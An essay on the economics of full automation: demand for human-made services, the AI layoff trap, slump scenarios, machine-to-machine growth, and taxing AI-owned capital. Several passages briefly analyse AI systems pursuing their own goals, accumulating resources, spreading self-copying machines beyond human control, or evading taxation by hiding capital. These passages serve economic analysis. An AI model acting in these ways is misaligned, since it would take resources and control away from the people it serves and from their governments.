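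This result depends on firms being able to substitute capital for labour fairly easily. Hubmer estimates the elasticity of substitution to be above 1, while most studies, including those that Jones and Tonetti rely on, put it below 1. Hubmer's estimate may be higher because it counts substitution along the whole supply chain, such as buying parts from a more automated supplier.

Hubmer's results also concern labour-intensive goods, which buyers don't necessarily want a human to provide. A rich family may spend a lot on lawyers without caring whether a person drafts the contract, so the luxury effect could be much weaker after full automation than Hubmer measured.

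Clearly human-intrinsic goods are a tiny part of the economy. Trammell reports that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, slightly less than mining, and that the sector's wages make up less than 0.6%. Only about half of the sector's income goes to its workers, because the owners of theatres, stadiums and equipment also need a return. If people spent all their money on arts and recreation and the workers' share of the sector's income stayed the same, those workers would receive about 55% of GDP, somewhat less than all workers do now.

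### Who would earn the money

A high labour share would do little for most people if a few stars earned nearly all of it. For example, wages could make up half of all income in an economy with 100 people and an output of 100 units. If one singer earned 45 units, the other 99 people would share the remaining 5 units of wages, or about 0.05 each. Labour's share would be 50%, not far below today's, but almost nobody could make a living from work. Trammell also notes that wages could shrink to almost nothing as a share of GDP if you leave out a few top entertainers.

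Recordings and broadcasts make this outcome more likely, since one footballer can entertain a billion people. Willemyns objects in *At least you're likable* that when human presence is the scarce good, people need not all compete to top a single ranking. A local music teacher only has to be good company for a few dozen pupils, not better than every other teacher in the world. Imas likewise says that people in the relational sector won't need to be Picasso.

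But customers' time limits how many people such work can employ. An hour of one-to-one care takes an hour of both the provider's and the customer's time. If everyone worked 35 hours a week in jobs like this, the average person would have to spend 35 hours a week as a customer, which is possible, especially since small children and frail people need more care than that. Performing to large audiences can't come close to employing everyone. If each person gave a one-hour concert to 1,000 people every week, each would have to attend 1,000 hours of concerts a week, but a week has only 168.

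Mass employment would depend mostly on personal care, teaching and hospitality, or on work such as tailoring and cooking that takes little of the customer's time. Customers often don't meet the tailor or the cook, so they would need a reliable way to know that a person did the work. They would also need to be able to afford it, and many might not if their own wages had fallen.

### What to measure

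Data on how much people would pay to keep a human in a particular service would be the most useful addition to the evidence. Imas told Patel that economists don't have this data, and proposed asking people to choose between versions of a service that differ in price and in which tasks a person does. For example, a patient might choose between a fully automated clinic and one where a doctor delivers the diagnosis. The choices should involve real money, because Abel and Johnson's participants did not act on their stated preferences. Some of the machine versions should also be cheaper and better than the human ones, since the argument is about that situation.

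Researchers would then need to repeat the test with people at different incomes. If people still pay only $10 extra for a human when incomes have risen tenfold, human work will become a negligible part of spending. If the extra payment rises faster than income, Imas's case becomes much stronger.

Researchers could test Trammell's point about new goods by comparing households with the same real income ten years apart. If the later households spend a smaller share on goods and services provided by people, new machine-made goods are probably drawing spending away from human-provided ones. Comparing rich and poor households in a single year would be a weaker test, because those households all choose from the same range of products.

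Time-use surveys could show whether people still choose human drivers, tutors and therapists where good machine versions are cheap and no longer a novelty. Median pay and employment in these services would show whether the money spent on them reaches ordinary workers.

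## Whether an economy needs human customers

Most people rely on wages to pay for human-made services. A common objection to full automation extends this point to everything on sale. If machines do all the work and nobody earns a wage, who will buy what the machines make? Reich (2026), in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, reports that people deeply involved in AI have no answer, and hopes that AI company leaders will realise how much they need a public with money to spend.

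The objection combines two questions. One is whether mass layoffs could cause a slump because workers stop spending and nobody else makes up the difference. The other is whether an economy could keep producing and growing in the long run with hardly any human buyers. If it could, AI companies wouldn't need the public Reich has in mind.

### How layoffs cost firms their customers

Suppose ten firms sell to the same workers. One firm replaces a worker who earns $100 a day with a machine that costs $60, saving $40. The worker now spends $50 a day less, $5 less at each firm. The firm that made the layoff is still $35 better off, but the other nine lose $45 in sales between them. If all ten firms do the same, each saves $40 and loses $50 in sales.

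A firm that doesn't automate does even worse, because it loses $45 in sales and saves nothing. Every firm therefore has a reason to automate, even if it can foresee the outcome.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, build a model of this in which each further job is harder to automate than the last:

share of jobs a firm automates = (saving per job − lost sales per job ÷ number of firms) ÷ difficulty

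share that would earn the firms most = (saving per job − lost sales per job) ÷ difficulty

In one example, automating a job saves 70% of the wage but reduces the firms' combined sales by 35% of the wage. If difficulty is 1 and there are very many firms, they automate 70% of jobs, although their profits would be highest at 35%. By these equations, competition leaves them with no more profit than if they had automated nothing. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear all the lost sales itself.

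The result depends on where the worker's $100 goes. In the ten-firm example, $60 goes to whoever supplies the machine and $40 to the firm's owners. If the supplier and owners spent as much of it at the ten firms as the worker did, the firms would lose nothing. The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing there, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains when some of the owners' income returns to the firms. The model also covers only one sector, so money no longer spent at clothes shops could go to a shipyard or a chip factory instead. The model is better evidence that consumer businesses could automate too much than that the whole economy would shrink.

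The effect reverses if displaced workers soon find better-paid jobs. Each layoff then brings other firms more customers, and firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely for now, because workers displaced in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses of income.

### Citrini's scenario and "Ghost GDP"

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* brought the idea to a much wider audience in February 2026. It is written as a financial memo from June 2028, and Citrini Research calls it a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI, which allows more layoffs. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber.

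Shops and restaurants depend heavily on office workers in this scenario, because the best-paid tenth of Americans do more than half of all consumer spending. A 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3% to 4%. Software companies then default on their loans, and investors begin to doubt that people who had always paid their mortgages on time will keep doing so.

Citrini Research uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". Its example is a chip cluster in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan but generates none of their spending on lunches or holidays.

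The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Economic Forces, 2026) that no such output can exist, because every dollar of output is a dollar of somebody's income. Labour's share falls from 56% to 46% in the scenario, so the other ten points must go to owners, who spend or save them. In one of Citrini's own examples, a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. The $15 million it saves goes to its shareholders as profit or to its customers as lower prices.

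Albrecht is right about Ghost GDP, but the accounting doesn't rule out a slump, since output equals income in a depression too. If owners try to save more than firms want to invest, some goods go unsold. Firms then produce less, and incomes fall until saving matches investment.

Albrecht's other main reply is that falling prices slow the spiral. Tyler Cowen makes a similar case in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026). He expects people to spend eagerly on remarkable new products, and points out that falling prices make the money people already have worth more. But falling prices also make debts harder to repay, and Citrini's scenario includes many debts. A family whose income falls by 30% along with all prices can still afford the same groceries, but its mortgage payment stays the same.

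Cowen also argues that AI's owners can't earn billions unless prices are low enough for most people to buy a lot, since the revenue has to come from somewhere. That is true if AI companies sell mainly to people or to businesses that serve people, but not if they can sell to each other.

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that the scenario requires owners to leave their extra income unspent (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). It also expected the rising cost of compute to limit how many workers companies would replace.

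### What could prevent a slump

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas (2026) imagines an island where 100 workers gather fish and coconuts with equipment that belongs to ten owners. Machines take over both jobs and could supply 10,000 units a day. The workers now have no income, and the owners want only ten fish and ten coconuts each, so the machines produce 200 units and otherwise stand idle.

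He then works through a less extreme case, in which workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. Some spending doesn't depend on income, and there is no investment:

output = spending that doesn't depend on income ÷ (1 − share of extra income spent)

| | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| Share of extra income spent, on average | 62% | 23.5% |
| Spending that doesn't depend on income | 38 | 40 |
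| Output | 100 | 52 |

Output falls by nearly half even though the economy could produce far more than before. Imas thinks a real economy would probably avoid this, because automation would be more gradual, rich people would find new things to want, and governments would step in.

Transfers could fill the gap. Each unit that moves from an owner to a worker raises spending by 0.7 units, so bringing output back to 100 would take a transfer of about 52 units, almost everything the workers lost. Citrini Research warns that tax revenue would fall just when the government needed it, because most taxes are on people's pay. But the income would still exist, and with enough political support the government could tax the owners who receive it.

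Central banks could also help. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which workers spend everything they earn. If the central bank doesn't respond to automation, owners' total spending on consumption and investment stays the same:

output = owners' spending ÷ owners' share of income

If owners spend 40 units and receive 40% of output, output is 100. If AI raises their share to 43%, output falls to 93, although the economy could eventually produce 110. Lower interest rates can close this gap by encouraging owners to consume and companies to invest. Workers still consume less at first, but later they consume more than before automation.

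Citrini Research says interest rate cuts can't fix the crisis because they don't change what AI can do. Rate cuts wouldn't bring back the product manager's old job, but they could still keep total spending up. Fornaro and Wolf find two limits to how well they work. Early on, keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages, which come about through inflation because employers rarely cut pay in dollars. Later, demand may be so weak that even an interest rate of zero is too high. Employment subsidies would help with both problems by making workers cheaper to hire and raising their incomes. In this example, a shift of only three percentage points in income shares causes the slump, while labour's share falls by ten points in Citrini's scenario.

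Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare policies by whether they reduce excessive layoffs. A universal basic income may support demand, but it adds to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates, so firms would automate just as much with it. A 30% tax on profits would cut the first firm's $35 gain to $24.50, but the firm would still make the layoff. A tax of $45 on each automated job would turn the gain into a loss.

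More investment could also prevent a slump. When Imas adds investment to his example, it makes up 15% of output before AGI and would have to exceed 50% afterwards to keep output at 100. If it stayed at 15%, output would fall to about 37. He considers 50% unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. Machines that can build more machines might provide those opportunities. The economy would then avoid a slump, but with more than half of its output going to investment, people would be less important as customers.

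Too much spending can also be a problem. Imas describes a model by Benzell and colleagues in which automation cuts wages, so young workers save less and the stock of machines shrinks. National income rises by 7.8% at first but ends up 4.2% below where it started. Giving money to the people most likely to spend it would help in a slump but could reduce saving further.

### An old argument about machines that make machines

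More than a century ago, the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued that an economy could grow without selling more to consumers. Luxemburg quotes him in *The Accumulation of Capital* as saying that production creates its own market. A mine buys machines, the machine maker buys steel and the steelworks buys ore. If the industries expand in the right proportions, each can sell its output to the others, and total demand can grow even while total consumption falls. Tugan-Baranovsky blamed economic crises on industries growing out of proportion rather than on workers' poverty. He later imagined an extreme case in which machines had replaced every worker except one, who ran them all and used them to make new machines.

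He thought the process was already visible because mining and machine-building were growing faster than consumer-goods industries. The German Marxist Karl Kautsky, who reviewed his work in *Theories of Crises* (1902), called this an illusion. Peasants once grew flax and made it into linen at home, but now hundreds of firms might contribute to one shirt, including those that made the rails and engines for carrying the cotton. More people were making machines, but the machines were still used to produce consumer goods. Old industrial countries could miss this because much of what they made helped produce consumer goods elsewhere. According to the HET Website, Kautsky also argued that weak demand at home pushed countries to look for foreign markets, an idea Rosa Luxemburg later developed.

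Luxemburg objected that Tugan-Baranovsky's only proof was a set of sums copied from Marx. Such sums can be continued indefinitely on paper, but that doesn't show that real capitalists would behave as the sums assume. She also argued that a socialist economy, planned entirely around human needs, would put even more of its work into making machines, because machines save labour. But she conceded that Marx's diagram, taken by itself, could be read as Tugan-Baranovsky read it.

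Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, added that industries must also keep production in proportion to consumption. Expanding production means hiring more workers, who need food and clothes.

Kautsky and Bukharin gave the better account of their own time, when no mine could run without miners. Bukharin's point is much weaker if machines do the mining. Luxemburg's objection is harder to dismiss, because showing that the sums balance doesn't explain why anyone would want to keep making machines just to make more machines.

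### Von Neumann's growth model

In 1937, the mathematician John von Neumann published a model of an economy in which each process turns some goods into other goods one period later. Workers enter the model only through the food and other necessities they consume, which count as inputs in the same way as fuel. The economy reinvests everything else it produces. Von Neumann showed that such an economy has a maximum steady growth rate, and that the interest rate equals this growth rate.

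His method works just as well with no workers. Suppose an economy has 100 robots and 200 units of power equipment, all of which wear out within a year. Two companies use them as follows:

| | Robots used | Power units used | Output after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot company | 60 | 80 | 120 robots |
| Power company | 40 | 120 | 240 power units |

Suppose a robot company and a power company are each other's only customers. A robot costs $2 and a power unit costs $1. Each company uses $200 of goods to make $240 worth. The power company buys 40 robots for $80, and the robot company spends that $80 on 80 power units. The economy now has 20% more of both goods. If the companies repeat the process on a larger scale each year, the economy is about six times as large after ten years.

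Suppose people now take 10% of each year's output for their own use. The companies have $432 of goods left to reinvest instead of $480, so the economy grows by 8% a year instead of 20%. If people take a sixth of the output, growth stops. This economy can keep going without human customers, and their consumption slows its growth because it leaves less to reinvest.

The example leaves out anything companies can't make more of. If land for power equipment ran short, each extra robot would add less than the last, until reinvestment earned nothing. The companies would then have to find another use for their output or produce less.

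### When companies sell mainly to each other

cousin_it calls the "who will buy" objection a fallacy, because demand is worth something to a seller only if the buyer offers something in return. Lions would gladly eat any amount of food, but nobody gets rich by feeding them.

The same reasoning applies to the idea that companies will support a basic income to keep their customers. Suppose a government taxes companies $100, gives the money to people without jobs, and they spend it all at those companies. The companies get their $100 back, but they have given away $100 worth of goods. They lose little if their machines would otherwise stand idle, as in a slump. But if the machines could have been making more machines, the companies give up that growth. Reich's hope that AI leaders will see how much they need consumers is therefore more realistic in a slump than in the long run.

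cousin_it suggests growth itself as the final good in an economy without human buyers. AI companies would own land, trade with each other and expand by economic or military means. A few might have people in charge, but competition would make them behave like the rest. In the robot economy, a company that reinvests everything is about eight times as large after 20 years as one that started at the same size and pays out 10% of its output each year. That doesn't prove the larger company could take over the smaller one, which depends on whether property rights still protect slow-growing owners. cousin_it thinks this world is the most likely future but gives no estimate of how likely.

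Mao (2025), in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, asks why companies haven't already escaped recessions by investing more and selling to each other. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all grew quickly for a time through investment and government spending, but these booms ended. Mao argues that investment stops when it no longer earns a return, and that until now it has needed people to stay profitable. Cars, for example, made other industries more productive mainly by making people more mobile. If AI could come up with inventions and spread them through the economy, machines could take over people's role in keeping investment profitable.

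Mao probably gives people too much of the credit, since electric motors and freight trains also raised productivity by moving things other than people. But Mao makes the useful general point that companies can't create lasting growth just by agreeing to buy from each other. In the robot economy, trade continues because each round of production yields more than it uses.

In Mao's account, the change starts with layoffs and failing small businesses, while new companies move into AI and the infrastructure it needs. Consumer markets hold up because governments send out money and central banks cut interest rates, but trade among AI companies grows much faster and eventually becomes far larger than consumer trade. This scenario requires neither superintelligence nor the replacement of every worker.

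Mao suggests watching for high unemployment and low inflation during strong GDP growth, a falling share of household consumption, and rising profits from sales to other businesses. Inflation may be a poor guide, since Fornaro and Wolf expect automation to raise it at first. The consumption share also falls in any ordinary investment boom, so it would have to stay low for a long time to be a useful sign.

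Korinek described AI systems as economic actors several years earlier. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* explains a framework in which people and intelligent machines both supply labour and both use up scarce resources to maintain themselves, such as food for people and electricity for machines. Korinek thinks an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" is possible.

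He says companies such as Google and Facebook are the closest thing to such machines so far, citing the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. That spending shows how much companies will invest in computing, but it isn't evidence of machines consuming for themselves, because the servers handled people's searches and messages and people owned the companies' shares.

### Whose ends production serves

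Even if production must serve someone's ends, that someone doesn't have to be an ordinary customer. The modern form of Luxemburg's objection is that robots that build robots forever seem pointless, so somebody would eventually stop them or ask for something useful.

An economy without a mass market could still serve the people who own the robots. One reader of cousin_it's post pointed out that robots could build yachts for billionaires. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, rich people get satisfaction from holding wealth as well as from spending it, an assumption that fits how the richest 1% of Americans save. Someone who enjoys being the largest owner of robots has a reason to keep reinvesting, so production serves a human purpose even though human consumption stays small.

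Organisations with fixed missions can also keep buying things. Suppose a founder leaves a fortune to a trust with orders to keep enlarging a seed vault, and AI managers invest the money and run the vault. After the founder dies, nobody cares much about the seeds, but the trust goes on buying land, freezers and power because its rules require it.

AI systems might have goals of their own, whether or not their developers intended it. A system with the goal of mapping every star could trade with companies to pay for telescopes, which would make it a customer in the full sense.

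Production might even serve nobody. In the model mentioned earlier, from Ely and Szentes's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), self-copying machines drive human consumption to zero even though people own the firms and the firms try to maximize profit. If buyers could see exactly how each machine's software worked, they would pay less for machines that made too many copies of themselves, and those machines would die out.

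In the model, prices can't stop flawed machines from spreading unless information is perfect, even though nobody wants them to spread. A tiny flaw gives a machine a small advantage in copying itself and is very hard to detect. As the flaw gets smaller, the market's penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage does, so the flawed machines spread, and slightly worse ones can then spread too.

The model assumes that no government or owner notices falling consumption and switches the machines off. People would probably notice long before consumption reached zero, but whether they could act would depend on who still controlled the machines. The model is still a counterexample to the claim that pointless production is impossible, because competition can select for machines that multiply even if they serve no human purpose.

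### AI consumption and investment made for people

Consumption means buying things for their own sake, as a family does when it buys electricity to light its living room. An AI company, by contrast, buys electricity to run its servers. Mao calls such spending "AI consumption", but most of it is a cost of producing something else. It would become consumption only if the AI system wanted the result for itself.

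National accounts can't show this difference. Statisticians record final consumption only for households, governments and some charities, so they count anything a company buys as either investment or an input used up in production.

| Purchase | How statisticians record it | Who it ultimately serves |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre that helps doctors read scans | Investment | Patients |
| Electricity for that data centre | Input | Patients |
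| A data centre that designs more data centres | Investment | Depends on what the later ones do |
| A telescope for an AI system that wants to map the stars | Investment | The AI system |

A high investment share doesn't show that people have stopped mattering to the economy, since they may be investing now to consume more later. To find out, researchers could trace AI companies' sales through the supply chain and measure how much eventually reaches households, directly or through organizations such as hospitals and shops. If the economy grew for decades while consumption per person barely rose, it would be hard to argue that the investment was for people.

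Even owners who plan to consume may never do so. In the robot economy, an owner who waits another year can have 20% more, and the same is true the year after. An owner who always waits will die with an enormous number of robots without ever having used one.

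## How small a market humans could become

If owners keep putting off consumption for the sake of growth, human buyers could make up a shrinking share of all spending even as they get richer. They start with a dominant share. American households were spending at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to official data in the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Personal Consumption Expenditures*. That is roughly 68% of GDP, almost the same as the 67.7% that FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* gives for mid-2024. The figure excludes public services that people also consume, such as schools.

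Spending on AI is tiny by comparison. Juniewicz (2026) estimated in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* that investment in AI data centres, computers and networking equipment was about 0.8% of US GDP in early 2026. The official accounts don't list AI separately, so Epoch AI, which published the analysis, inferred the figure by counting business spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend as AI investment, then adding data centre construction and its own estimate for networking. If companies are cutting back on ordinary computers to pay for AI, the true share is higher.

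AI accounts for a much larger share of the growth in spending than of total spending. FRED's *Private fixed investment* shows that spending on computers rose 73.3% in the year to early 2026. Household consumption rose 6.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in that quarter. Investment of all kinds contributed 3.74 percentage points and household consumption 2.78, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q3 2026 GDP Second Estimate*. But net exports subtracted 3.21 points, partly because American companies buy so many of their chips abroad.

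Companies still build data centres largely because they expect sales that trace back to people. A bank that rents computing power to answer phone calls, for example, is trying to keep its account holders. Even a data centre used just to train new models pays off only if somebody later pays to use those models. So today's boom isn't an economy in which machines produce for other machines, although it could leave behind much of the equipment for one.

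### Two growth rates

Suppose human consumption starts at 70 and grows by 3% a year, while all other spending starts at 30 and grows by 15%. After t years:

human share = (70 × 1.03^t) ÷ (70 × 1.03^t + 30 × 1.15^t)

| Years | Human consumption | All other spending | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 10 | 94 | 121 | 44% |
| 20 | 126 | 491 | 20% |
| 50 | 307 | 32,510 | 0.9% |

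People's share of all spending falls below half in about eight years. After 50 years they make up less than 1% of the market, but they consume more than four times as much as at the start, which is three times the size of the whole original economy.

The result depends almost entirely on the gap between the growth rates.

| Growth of human consumption | Growth of other spending | Human share after 20 years | Human share after 50 years | Human consumption after 50 years |
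|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 61% | 47% | 4.4 times the start |
| 3% | 8% | 47% | 18% | 4.4 times |
| 3% | 15% | 20% | 0.9% | 4.4 times |
| 3% | 30% | 2% | 0.002% | 4.4 times |
| 12% | 15% | 58% | 38% | 289 times |

With a gap of two percentage points, people's share of the market would fall below half after about 44 years. In the last row, people keep more than a third of the market after 50 years because their consumption grows nearly as fast as everything else.

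The calculation starts with too large a share for machines, because "all other spending" includes new houses, roads and teachers' pay, which nobody expects to grow by 15% a year. If only AI investment grew at that rate, starting from today's 0.8% of GDP, and everything else grew by 3%, AI investment would be about 7% of spending after 20 years and would take 44 years to reach half.

### What would keep the gap open

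The gap could last 50 years only if the return on new machines stayed high enough to fund 15% growth. Other spending would grow to about 1,080 times its starting size, and the economy would need far more energy and material unless each dollar of that spending used about a thousandth as much of both as before.

The human share of spending also depends on the price of machines, not just their number. Epoch AI notes that investment in computers has grown faster in real terms than in dollars, because each dollar buys better chips. If the quantity of machines and other non-consumer goods grew by 15% a year but their price fell by 10% a year relative to consumer goods, spending on them would grow by only 3.5% a year. After 50 years, people would still account for about 65% of spending, in an economy with a thousand times as many machines. Jones and Tonetti describe a fall in computing's share of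 business income, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

The people who own the machines, or the voters who can tax them, would also have to let the gap grow. That becomes stranger over time, because in the main example, doubling everybody's consumption would take 20% of output after 20 years but less than 1% after 50. So if the gap keeps growing, either people don't want the extra consumption or they have no way to get it.

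### From taxing wages to taxing machines

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, study what governments could do as people come to make up a smaller share of the economy, first as workers and then as buyers. Most tax revenue today comes from taxes on wages, and a smaller share comes from taxes on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages, with wage taxes ceasing to work in the first and consumption taxes in the second.

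| | Tax on wages | Tax on consumption | Tax on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main | Supporting | Supporting |
| Stage 1: people no longer earn much but still do most of the consuming | Irrelevant | Main | Supporting |
| Stage 2: AGI systems also absorb most resources | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main |

In the first stage, a government can't raise much by taxing wages because there are hardly any, but it can tax what people buy. Someone who earns $100 under a 25% sales tax can buy $80 of goods, the same as under a 20% wage tax. But a sales tax also reaches people who live off wealth, so it still raises money when wages disappear. Economists usually prefer it to a tax on investment returns, which discourages people from building the machines that produce the income.

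A tax on consumption fails in the second stage, when most output goes to things no person consumes. A 25% tax on human consumption raises 17.5% of output when that consumption is 70% of the economy, but only about 0.2% when it is 0.9%. The revenue could still be larger than it was at the start, as in the growth example, so it might pay for today's services, but it would not give people much of the new wealth.

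Korinek and Lockwood suggest several ways an economy could reach this stage. Ownership of AI could become so concentrated that the owners have nearly everything they want and reinvest the rest of their income. This could happen even if AI systems had no goals of their own. AGI systems could also pursue goals such as gathering resources or building infrastructure.

Which taxes make sense also depends on the stage. In the first stage, a tax on computing hardware would slow useful investment, and a tax on the AI services people buy would work better. In the second stage, hardware may be one of the few things still worth taxing.

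### The harvesting problem

Once an AI system owns all the capital, the government's problem resembles that of a village with a growing forest. The more wood the villagers cut this year, the smaller their forest will be next year. Korinek and Lockwood model this as an "optimal harvesting problem".

Each year the AI system uses its capital to produce output and spends part of the result on its own goals. The government takes a fixed fraction of what remains and gives it to people, who consume it. Whatever is left becomes next year's capital:

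human consumption = tax rate × resources left after the AI's own spending

next year's capital = (1 − tax rate) × resources left after the AI's own spending

Suppose the system starts the year with 1,000 units of capital and has 1,200 left after spending on its own goals. A 4% tax gives people 48 units and leaves 1,152, so the economy grows by 15.2%.

Raising the tax from 4% to 5% gives people 25% more to consume in the first year, but it makes the capital stock about 1% smaller the next year than it would have been, 2% smaller the year after, and so on. After about 21 years, the lost growth outweighs the higher rate, and people consume less than they would have at 4%. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on how much they care about the years after that.

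Economists describe this with a discount factor, β. If β is 0.96, satisfaction a year from now counts for 96% as much as satisfaction today, and satisfaction 50 years from now counts for about 13%. Korinek and Lockwood assume that each 1% increase in consumption adds the same amount to satisfaction, however rich people already are. The best tax rate is then:

tax rate = 1 − β

With a β of 0.96 the rate is 4%, and a more patient society with a β of 0.99 would choose 1%. In this version, neither the machines' productivity nor the AI system's goals affect the rate. More productive machines make waiting more rewarding, but they also make people richer later, when they will need the extra less, and the two effects cancel out.

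They don't cancel out under other assumptions. If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, it makes sense to take more now, while they are comparatively poor. Korinek and Lockwood calculate a tax rate of about 11% for a case with the same 20% pre-tax growth. The table shows what people would consume at each rate, starting from the same 1,000 units of capital. The last row shows the highest tax rate that doesn't shrink the capital stock.

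| Tax rate | Consumption now | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48 | 813 | 56,737 |
| 11% | 132 | 492 | 3,541 |
| 16.7% | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The 4% tax applies to the capital itself as well as to the year's gain, so it works like an annual wealth tax. In the example, it takes 48 of the 200 units the economy gains in a year, or 24%.

Under the tax, people receive a fixed fraction of a growing total, so their consumption grows as fast as the machine economy and their share never shrinks towards zero. The earlier gap between 3% and 15% can persist only if people have no claim to such a fraction.

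The discount factor depends on a moral judgement as well as on people's preferences. Most of the people who would enjoy the consumption in the table's last column are children or not yet born. A government that gave them the same weight as today's adults would set a much lower tax than one that discounted the future as much as its current voters do.

### Weinzierl's objections

Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, discussed an earlier draft for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. His *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) distinguishes between a second stage in which people control AI and one in which they don't.

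Weinzierl thinks that if people are in control, taxing capital will be easier than Korinek and Lockwood fear. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits, though theorists may dislike such taxes. Weinzierl thinks countries do this because the taxes make the economic system seem legitimate, a benefit that may outweigh the investment they discourage. The case for these taxes would be even stronger if the owners of AI had become extremely rich. Weinzierl adds that a small drop in investment would matter little in a world of abundance.

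Korinek and Lockwood partly accept this in their later version, where they say that existing corporate taxes could form the basis of a harvesting tax and thank Weinzierl for comments on the point. But a harvesting tax would have to cover the ordinary return on investment, which today's corporate taxes largely exempt by letting companies deduct interest and equipment depreciation. The 11% case also fits Weinzierl's remark about abundance, since it gives less weight to making rich people richer.

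Weinzierl asks why the AI would allow anyone to tax it if people are not in control, which is the more serious objection. In the model, the AI system owns everything but never hides its capital, moves it abroad or lobbies against the tax, and it spends the same fraction on its own goals whatever the tax rate. The formula shows how much a government should take if it can tax the AI at all, but gives no reason to think that a government could still do so.

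Weinzierl also considers the loss of jobs in the first stage more pressing than the loss of consumption in the second, and would rather subsidise meaningful work than rely on a universal basic income. Weinzierl seems right about the timing, since household consumption is still about two-thirds of American GDP.

### When a small share matters

Having only 0.9% of the market would not by itself show that buyers don't matter. The American national accounts show how misleading a share can be. According to FRED's *Table Data*, household consumption rose from 74% of GDP in 1929 to 81.8% in 1932, during the Depression. Households were buying little, but investment had collapsed, so their purchases were a larger part of a much smaller economy. The share then fell to 62.7% in 1941 and below 54% in 1942, because a government that people had elected chose to buy weapons for the war.

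Human consumption could be a small share of the economy and still be a lot of money. In the growth example, it reaches 307 after 50 years, so the industries that serve people could be more than four times as large as they are now. A shoe company can keep its customers even if another company sells a thousand times as much to data centres. As long as the shoe company can buy more machines and materials at a steady price, and earns the same return as other businesses, investors have no reason to close it.

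This reasoning fails when something people need is in fixed supply. Companies can build another factory to make more shoes, but they can't create another river to supply more water. Whether the reasoning holds for electricity depends on whether companies can keep building power stations.

Suppose a household spends $60,000 a year, including $1,500 on 10,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity at 15 cents per kWh. If its spending grows 3% a year, it will spend $263,000 a year after 50 years. If electricity supply has kept up with demand and the price is still 15 cents, the household can buy more than four times as much electricity with the same share of its budget.

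If nobody can generate any more electricity, and buyers as a whole keep spending the same fraction of their money on it, the price rises 328-fold along with total spending, to about $49 per kWh. The household's original 10,000 kWh would cost $492,000, nearly twice its whole budget. If it still spends 2.5% of its money on power, it can buy about 134 kWh a year, less than a typical refrigerator uses.

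The household's electricity and the human share of spending have both fallen to one seventy-fifth of what they were. People's share of spending determines how much they get of anything in fixed supply, but for goods the economy can make more of, what matters is how much money people have compared with the cost of production. A 0.9% share of spending could therefore leave people comfortable where supply can grow and ruin them where it is fixed.

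Most real goods fall between these extremes. A company can build a power station, but finding a site and connecting the station to the grid may take years, and other buyers can outbid households in the meantime. The land under a city is fixed, though people can build upwards or move away. Governments can also reserve water or power for households at a low price, which works as long as households have enough political influence to keep the rule.

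Even buyers who account for a large share of spending can be outbid. American home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4%, according to the first official estimate. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, writes that data centres "squeezed out" home building. If so, it happened when households did two-thirds of the economy's spending and AI investment made up about 1%. Data centre developers need only offer more than home builders for the same electricians, transformers or loans.

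The case is far from proven, though. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blames high mortgage rates and notes that housing investment had fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Heavy borrowing by AI companies might have pushed those rates up, but so might inflation and the rise in energy prices after the fighting with Iran. Evidence that builders lost crews or materials to data centre projects in the same towns would be more convincing than two national growth rates moving in opposite directions.

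### If AI systems need little for themselves

AI systems don't get hungry or want bigger houses. If they have no goals of their own, everything they produce might eventually serve human consumption.

Korinek and Lockwood's model includes a case like this, in which a nonprofit runs an AI system purely for people's benefit. The system spends nothing on itself. With a β of 0.96, it gives people 4% of its resources each year and reinvests the rest to give them more later.

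With the same numbers as before, people would consume 48 of the 200 units the economy gains in a year, or 24% of output after worn-out machines are replaced. That is about a third of the share of GDP that American households consume today, even though every machine would be working for people. If people chose to harvest 11%, their share would be 66%, close to today's. So an economy in which people consume 24% of output could be run entirely for their benefit, or it could be well on its way to leaving them behind.

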